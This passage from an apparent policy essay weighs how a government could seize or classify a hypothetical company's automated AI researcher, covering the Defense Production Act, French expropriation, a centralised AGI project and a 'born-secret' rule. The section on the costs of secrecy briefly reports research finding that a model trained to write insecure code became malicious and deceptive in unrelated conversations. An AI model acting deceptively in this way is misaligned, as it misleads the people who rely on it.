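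The price could still deter the government. Anthropic was valued at $380 billion in February 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth’s Anthropic Threat* (2026). That is more than 12 times the $30.4 billion the Defense Department requested for all its Defense Production Act work in fiscal 2027. A copy of one model would cost less, but a court would struggle to value it because leading American developers seldom sell their best weights.

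### Expropriation in French law

France's intellectual property code explicitly allows the state to expropriate all or part of an invention by decree, at any time, for the needs of national defence. If the state and the inventor cannot agree on a price, a court sets it in a closed hearing. The state can instead give itself a compulsory licence, which leaves the inventor with the title.

But the French power covers only inventions for which someone holds or has applied for a patent, so Ashcombe could avoid it the same way it avoids a secrecy order. French law also bars patents on mathematical methods and computer programs as such, which would exclude much of an AI system. A broader French law, rewritten in 2023, lets the government requisition people as well as goods and services when the nation faces a serious threat.

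### What an order could deliver

If Congress did authorise the government to take Ashcombe's automated researcher, officials would need several things, and an order would be better at securing some of them than others.

| Part | What an order could deliver | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | A complete copy | The company could encrypt, delete or quietly alter the files |
| Code | A complete copy | It may depend on the company's other software and on how its machines are set up |
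| Algorithmic secrets | Documents and testimony | Much of the reasoning may never have been written down |
| Computing hardware | Machines, or time on them | Other customers may be using the same data centre |
| Staff know-how | Very little | Engineers can resign |

The weights are the easiest part to take because they are files, which someone with the right passwords could copy in hours or days. They are also the easiest part to lose, since the same person could delete them before officials arrived. Deletion might be a crime once an order existed, but a prosecution would not restore the model. Officials would also have trouble proving that they had received the best version.

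The Defense Production Act's definition of "materials" includes technical information that goes with a product, so officials could argue that an order for the model also covered the instructions for running it. That would help them get the code and written methods, but not the engineers' knowledge of which failed experiments had been informative.

Computing power suits the act best, because cloud companies already sell it. The government could put its own work first in a data centre without owning the building or learning anything about the other customers.

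The act is least suited to taking over know-how. The act's priority power expressly excludes contracts of employment, and the Thirteenth Amendment forbids involuntary servitude. Outside a military draft, the government could not force Ashcombe's engineers to stay, though it could pay them to. When Sawyer took over the steel mills, he asked the companies' presidents to keep running the mills for the government. This arrangement worked because managers and workers mostly carried on as before, but AI engineers with offers from other companies might not.

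The government could run a finished model without its makers. Los Alamos already runs OpenAI models on its own supercomputer, though by agreement with the company. Keeping a model up to date is harder. The judges who ruled against Anthropic wrote that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", which fairly describes a seized model whose developers have left.

Ashcombe's system could be an exception. Because it proposes and tests improvements by itself, some of the know-how that engineers usually keep in their heads is in its files. A government with the weights, the code and enough chips might be able to keep improving the system with a small staff of its own. It would still need people who could tell whether the system was working properly, and the people who built the system would know it best. But as a company automates more of its AI research, its employees'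 freedom to leave gives it less protection against a takeover.

### A central project without nationalisation

Some proposals would put the most advanced AI work under the government from the start. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at all mental work. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) examines how such a project might work but does not recommend one. She cites a RAND Corporation finding that companies may be unable to protect their weights from foreign states without government help. She also warns that a careless project could harm national security more than leaving the work to companies would.

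Her design would need action by Congress. It includes a board of technical experts with the legal power to approve or block major decisions, such as training a new model. The original Manhattan Project is an imperfect precedent because the government paid for nearly all of it, while companies own the leading AI models and employ the people who understand them.

Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that the government could avoid formal nationalisation by using the allocation power to claim most of the computing power needed to train the largest models. This would in effect ban such training outside the government's own project, though the companies would keep their names, shareholders and existing models. She notes that a literal reading of the act seems to allow this, but that its feasibility is contested, especially without the approval of Congress or the courts. The order would also need the findings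 about scarcity and market disruption, since it would control the general distribution of chips.

Officials have milder ways to influence a company, including contract terms, export licences and the threat of labelling it a supply chain risk. They can also buy shares. In June 2026 a Senate panel proposed limiting the Pentagon's direct investments in companies and creating a board to oversee them (Williams, 2026, *NDAA provisions would reshape Pentagon’s use of ownership stakes in private companies*). A shareholder can vote and ask questions, but a minority stake does not normally entitle its holder to a copy of the product.

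Baker observes that officials can sometimes get a result just by having a power, without using it. Developers other than Anthropic accepted the Pentagon's terms, and OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 when officials asked. But Anthropic refused the Pentagon while facing two threats at once, and the government then chose to do without Claude rather than test its power to compel the company. This kind of control seems to work when a company values its relationship with the government more than what officials want it to give up.

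Ashcombe wants no federal contract and has no foreign customers, so much of this pressure would have little effect on it. But if it rented its computing power, an allocation order to its cloud provider could leave the automated researcher with no machines to run on. That would stop the system without giving it to the government.

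## The case for and against a born-secret rule for AI

Congress could respond to companies like Ashcombe, the hypothetical company with an automated AI researcher, by extending the born-secret rule to AI. Some who favour this idea and some who fear it assume that secrecy would give the government control of the technology. Nuclear history offers some support for this assumption, but the government also controlled nuclear work through uranium, contracts and permits.

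### What the law would say

A law modelled on the Atomic Energy Act might cover "all data concerning" methods that greatly increase what general-purpose AI systems can do, or greatly reduce the computing power needed to train them. A method would become secret as soon as a person or a machine worked it out, even if no official knew about it. It would stay secret until an agency released it, though the agency could clear particular people to share it before then.

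*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty, defines restricted research in more detail. It would restrict research that materially advances the world toward artificial superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at all mental tasks. This would include better training methods for general-purpose systems, ways of training them outside monitored data centres, and improvements in AI chips. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, would remain unrestricted. An international body would decide which restricted research could continue under monitoring and which had to stop, and could revise the definitions.

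Congress could also choose a weaker rule that made private research secret only after an official decided to classify it. Ashcombe could then publish its training method at any time before that decision, whereas a true born-secret rule would bind the company as soon as it developed the method.

### Who has proposed or discussed it

In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) examine whether American courts would accept a licensing system for releasing AI models and a system for classifying AI research, which they think only Congress could create. They call both policies "sound" but say they are not specifically endorsing a push for either. Aaron Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which produced the draft treaty.

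The treaty goes well beyond secrecy. The United States and China would lead a group of countries that banned training runs above 10^24 computing operations and monitored those above 10^22. They would also ban some research, because better methods would let developers build more capable systems within those limits. The Atomic Energy Act, by contrast, does not forbid creating restricted data.

Scher and colleagues cite both the born-secret rule and the Invention Secrecy Act as precedents. They write that secrecy orders let the government prohibit inventors from using their inventions, but the act's criminal section covers only publication and disclosure. Neither law is therefore a good precedent for banning research that a company keeps to itself. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for their proposed treaty.

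A later paper, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), lists 28 ways to check whether people are obeying such restrictions. Scher leaves open what research governments should restrict.

The most widely repeated claim that American officials have considered classifying AI comes from two opponents of the idea. On a July 2024 podcast about why they were supporting Donald Trump for president, the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz said they had warned the Biden White House that regulating AI technology, rather than its uses, could mean banning some kinds of mathematics. According to Fortune (2024), Andreessen said officials had replied, "verbatim," that the government had made whole areas of physics secret in the nuclear era and would "classify any area of math" that seemed to be leading in a bad direction.

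Later versions are milder. Mind Matters quotes one from January 2025 in which officials would classify mathematics or AI only "if we need to". In AWG's *A Conversation with Ben Horowitz* (2026), Horowitz recalls an official answering, "Yes, we can do that." The first version describes an intention, while Horowitz's describes a power the official believed the government had.

Neither man names the official in these accounts. Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* quotes the pair as saying they met President Biden's chief of staff, his national security adviser and his commerce secretary, among others. It also calls their broader description of Biden's AI policy false. Sam Altman of OpenAI has disputed Andreessen's account of the meetings, according to All Global News' *Sam Altman Disputes Marc Andreessen's Account of AI Meetings with Biden Administration*, but he seems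 to be disputing whether officials favoured a few large companies. It is unclear whether any official has publicly denied the remark about classification.

An official may well have said something like this, but it is poor evidence of a plan. Biden's 2023 order on AI required companies to report on their models, not to keep their research secret. The remark, at least as Andreessen reported it in 2024, is also partly wrong about the history. He quoted the official as saying that the classified physics research "vanished", but much of it continued in government laboratories, and officials reopened most basic research within a few years of the war.

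### The argument from secrecy to control

The argument that secrecy would bring control depends on six premises:

1. The government can define the dangerous information.
2. It can learn that a company has the information.
3. The courts would allow it to restrict disclosure.
4. Secrecy would bring security clearances and rules for the company's buildings and computers.
5. Those rules would move important decisions from the company to the government.
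6. The company would comply.

### Defining the dangerous information

An AI researcher with a new training method often can't tell whether it matters, whereas a physicist who calculates how a warhead compresses its fuel knows that the work concerns weapons. Scher notes that many ideas work in small experiments but fail in large ones, and that several of the most important innovations bring different benefits at different scales. A method could therefore be born secret months before its inventor could know that the rule covered it.

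The purpose of the research may not help decide what the rule should cover either. Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in a 2017 paper mainly about machine translation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer cut the computing needed for a given level of performance by a factor of about seven, equivalent to roughly two years of normal progress. An exemption for research on particular uses, such as translation, might have let the researchers publish the paper.

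An agency could reduce the uncertainty by answering researchers' questions and publishing lists of restricted subjects, as the draft treaty proposes. But the more people relied on those answers, the more the system would resemble ordinary classification, in which an official decides what is secret. The lists would also need frequent updates. Mark and Scher calculate that getting approval just to collect new information from companies can take more than 200 days, and they want Congress to exempt AI regulators from such procedures. An exemption would let the agency update the lists faster, but it would give researchers less chance to object to a bad definition.

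Ashcombe's system makes the problem worse, because it might produce hundreds of possible training methods a day. Most would be worthless, but nobody would know which until the system had tested them. The government could probably define known methods well enough to restrict them, but it would have much more trouble defining discoveries nobody has made yet, which are the reason for having a born-secret rule.

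### Learning who has it

A secrecy rule does not reveal to the government who has a secret. If Ashcombe obeyed it perfectly and told nobody about its system, officials would not hear about the system either. *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO* (Boak and O'Brien, 2026) reports that the chief of staff arranged to meet Anthropic's chief executive about Mythos in April 2026, but Anthropic had itself announced that model.

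Congress could add a duty to report, and the draft treaty includes a secure system for reporting accidental discoveries. Officials would still need a way to find people who did not report. Scher cites a study of the methods used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The inventors of about half of those methods had developed them with less computing power than eight of Nvidia's widely used H100 AI chips. He knows of no reliable way to find every group of chips that small.

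Large companies are easier to watch. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and report a common belief that only hundreds of people are critical to the most advanced work. A government could place auditors in those companies, use software to review their code, and pay whistleblowers. Scher suggests copying the Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives people who report financial wrongdoing 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects. Researchers also need many more chips to test a promising method at full scale, and large data centres are hard to hide.

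This premise is therefore fairly strong for well-known companies, but only if the government has the power to inspect them. That power is part of the government's claim to be told about discoveries. Once officials could read Ashcombe's code and interview its engineers, they would learn nothing more by making the method secret.

### What the courts would allow

Mark and Scher expect courts to treat a ban on publishing AI research as a classic prior restraint. They think the government would have to meet the strict test from the Pentagon Papers case by showing that publication would cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage. But that test comes from Justice Stewart's separate opinion, so judges may have somewhat more freedom than Mark and Scher suggest.

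In September 2025 they wrote that AI had not yet shown the kind of destructive power that the government could cite for nuclear weapons. The government could make a stronger case now. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reports that Mythos was so good at exploiting software flaws that the White House opposed letting Anthropic expand access to it from about 50 companies to 120.

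Evidence that a finished model is dangerous is weak evidence that a research paper is dangerous. Someone would have to use the paper to train a model, which takes time, money and chips, and then someone would have to misuse the model. The government could reply that it has to act before publication, because nobody can recall a published method. Judge Warren accepted a similar argument in the *Progressive* case, but no appeals court has endorsed it.

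A law that restricted weights or running systems, rather than publication, would probably face a weaker First Amendment challenge.

| What the law forbids | Likely First Amendment protection | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a paper about a training method | Strongest, especially for academics | It explains ideas to other people |
| Publishing the training code | Strong, but courts also consider what the code can do | Engineers read and discuss it |
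| Sharing the weights | Weaker and unsettled | People run weights rather than read them |
| Offering the public access to a model | Unsettled | People use models to speak and to receive information, but the law could target dangerous abilities |
| Running a system privately | Probably weakest | Running it need not communicate anything to anyone |

Mark and Scher compare weights to object code because both instruct a machine rather than a person. Critics could answer that publishing weights lets other researchers study a model, and that a language model's function is to produce language. The Supreme Court has not ruled on weights or models' answers. Mark and Scher advise lawmakers to assume that models are highly protected, which seems prudent.

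Even if the First Amendment protects models, a licensing system for releasing them might survive. On one view, it would need clear standards, prompt decisions and access to a court, and the government would have to justify each refusal. A rule aimed at what models can do, rather than the ideas they express, would face an easier legal test. Courts have upheld several such controls on software. In 2008, for example, a federal court in Arizona upheld an indictment for illegally exporting nuclear simulation software, despite the accused engineer's argument that code is speech.

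A rule aimed at particular content, such as instructions for making biological weapons, would be harder to defend. Mark and Scher still see some hope for it in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). In that case, the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving certain help to designated terrorist groups, even training in peaceful conflict resolution, and did not require the government to prove that an attack was imminent. But the case concerned help to specific groups, and a developer who publishes weights may not know who will use them.

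A born-secret rule therefore targets the wrong activity for a government that wants control. It would restrict publication but leave Ashcombe free to run its system, which the Constitution probably protects far less. A law requiring a licence to run the most dangerous systems would have a better chance in court.

The government might avoid a challenge for years if the rule affected only companies like Ashcombe. Ashcombe does not want to publish, so it would have little reason to sue. The first lawsuit would more likely come from the opponent the government should least want to face, a university researcher who had found the same method and wanted to publish it.

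### From clearances to decisions

Private nuclear companies accepted security clearances mostly because they wanted data from the government. AI companies already have their own data, so Congress would have to impose clearances on them directly.

It could do so, but the same First Amendment objections would apply, since the rule would restrict what engineers could say to their own colleagues. The government could also require secured rooms without personal devices, monitoring software on work computers and full-time auditors. Scher proposes these measures to enforce a ban on research, but they could also protect secrets. He points out that government inspectors have been stationed at every American nuclear power plant since 1978.

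Many AI engineers are foreign nationals, and a strict clearance system might force companies to do without them. That would be expensive, but the system would still be possible. Officials could make exceptions for AI, as they did for immigrants such as Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard on the Manhattan Project.

If Congress imposed these rules on Ashcombe, the company would need official approval to show its method to a new engineer, an investor or another cloud provider. The government would therefore control some important business decisions, but Ashcombe would still choose what problems to give its automated researcher, how many chips to use and whether to switch it off.

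The agency might gain that influence indirectly. If Ashcombe needed dozens of clearances to expand, officials could delay them until the company dropped a project they disliked. The Atomic Energy Commission used its permits in a similar way. This pressure would work best on a company that was hiring quickly or needed outside investors. Ashcombe's automated researcher may let it grow with few new employees, so officials would have fewer clearances to withhold.

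### Whether companies would comply

Most companies would probably obey a rule against disclosing their best methods, because they already want to keep those methods from competitors. Criminal penalties would make them more careful. Scher guesses that outlawing frontier AI research would reduce the effort put into it to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative. His estimate is also for a ban on the research itself, which would threaten companies far more than a secrecy rule would.

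Complying with a secrecy rule is also much easier than accepting official direction about what to build. *How the world's top AI models were revived* (Axios, 2026) reports a US official's claim that, during Anthropic's dispute over export controls, the company eventually understood that it needed to be on the same side as the government. That is the government's version, and Anthropic's most advanced models were offline at the time. A few months earlier, the company had refused the Pentagon's contract terms and lost its military business. Techdirt cites reports that Meta would not let the administration review its models before release.

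These cases suggest that a company will often cooperate when officials can take away something it needs. A secrecy rule would give officials little to take away from Ashcombe, which already wants secrecy. The rule could help officials control the company if Congress also added inspections, clearances and a licence to operate. But most of that control would come from the added powers, which Congress could grant without making any research secret.

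### What slower spread would be worth

The best argument for a born-secret rule is that it might slow the spread of dangerous methods, even if it gave the government no control over the company that discovered them. The gain could be large if the method was as important as the transformer. A delay of a few months might be enough to fix software flaws that a new model could exploit, or to prepare defences against misuse.

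Leading AI companies already keep their best methods secret, so a born-secret law would mainly affect the other ways ideas spread. It would stop academics from publishing similar discoveries. Engineers who shared a secret method with a new employer could face prison, rather than just a lawsuit from their former employer. This may be the law's most useful feature, because a valuable method can be simple enough for an engineer to remember.

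The same simplicity makes methods easy to steal. Scher thinks companies' security is unlikely to withstand well-resourced states. Under a born-secret rule, the government could punish an employee who leaked a method, but the rule would not by itself protect the company's computers from foreign hackers.

Horowitz argues that nuclear secrecy achieved nothing positive, because Soviet spies obtained the design of the bomb anyway. But the spying shows only that secrecy failed against one determined country. Secrecy worked better against Germany, whose reactor effort suffered after American physicists withheld their measurement of carbon.

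The nuclear record does not show that secrecy would work as well for AI. Mark and Scher note that only nine countries have nuclear weapons and that no terrorist group is publicly known to have one, and they suggest that secrecy may deserve some credit. But bomb-makers also need nuclear material, which is scarce. Someone who learns a better AI training method needs chips, which are expensive but far easier to buy or rent, and the method may reduce how many are needed.

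Foreign researchers could also find the same method themselves. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States stopped AI development alone, the closest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. Secrecy might extend that time by depriving foreign companies of American research. But an American law could not stop a Chinese laboratory from making or publishing the discovery, which is why Scher and colleagues propose a treaty. If the laboratory published the method, Americans might still be unable to discuss it freely until officials released it.

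### What secrecy would cost

A born-secret rule could also slow AI safety research. In 2025 researchers found that training a model to write insecure code could make it malicious and deceptive in unrelated conversations, as Mark and Scher describe. Developers needed to know this, but a rule covering information "concerning" training methods would plainly apply to it. A narrower definition would leave such work unrestricted, but many safety methods also make models more useful, so even careful officials would have trouble separating safety research from research that improves models in other ways.

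A company's own safety researchers could continue their work in secret, but they would lose the help of outsiders who might find their mistakes. Two companies might also discover the same danger and not be allowed to warn each other. Clearances could help if the government gave them to independent researchers as well as company staff. But those researchers could not tell the public what they had found, and they might hesitate to criticise the agency that cleared them.

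Secrecy would probably reduce other useful work. The studies of patent secrecy orders found less invention afterward in the affected fields. A born-secret rule for AI could have a wider effect, because people in many industries use general training methods. But those studies counted all lost invention as a harm, whereas supporters of this rule want to prevent some inventions.

A born-secret rule might also favor established companies over new ones. A start-up that independently found a restricted method could not explain it to investors who lacked clearances, while a large company with cleared staff could keep using it. Andreessen warned in 2024 that Biden's order would create an "OPEC of AI". That was an exaggeration, but the criticism would fit a born-secret rule better.

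### Secrecy as protection for the company

Ashcombe might welcome a born-secret rule. Suppose it reported its automated researcher to a small office in the Energy Department, and the office confirmed that the training method was secret. Ashcombe could then truthfully tell journalists, state regulators and most members of Congress that the law barred it from discussing the method. Officials in other agencies could learn how the system worked only if they had clearance and a reason to know.

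An engineer who thought the system was dangerous and described it to a newspaper might be breaking her contract today, but under a born-secret rule she could go to prison. If the officials who knew about the system wanted to use it for their own purposes, few people would be able to object. Secrecy could therefore give a few executives and officials more power without giving the rest of the government any control.

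Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could misuse their treaty's monitoring powers, but think the present course is more dangerous because a private company could develop superintelligence and leave perhaps one to ten people in control of it. That risk is a good argument for outside oversight of companies like Ashcombe, but it does little to justify a rule that would limit knowledge of the system to the company and one government office.

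Congress could reduce this danger by requiring the office to inform the relevant congressional committees and by letting employees report concerns to cleared investigators outside it. Congress could also limit the secrecy to technical details, so that Ashcombe would still have to disclose publicly that the system existed, what it could do and who was using it.
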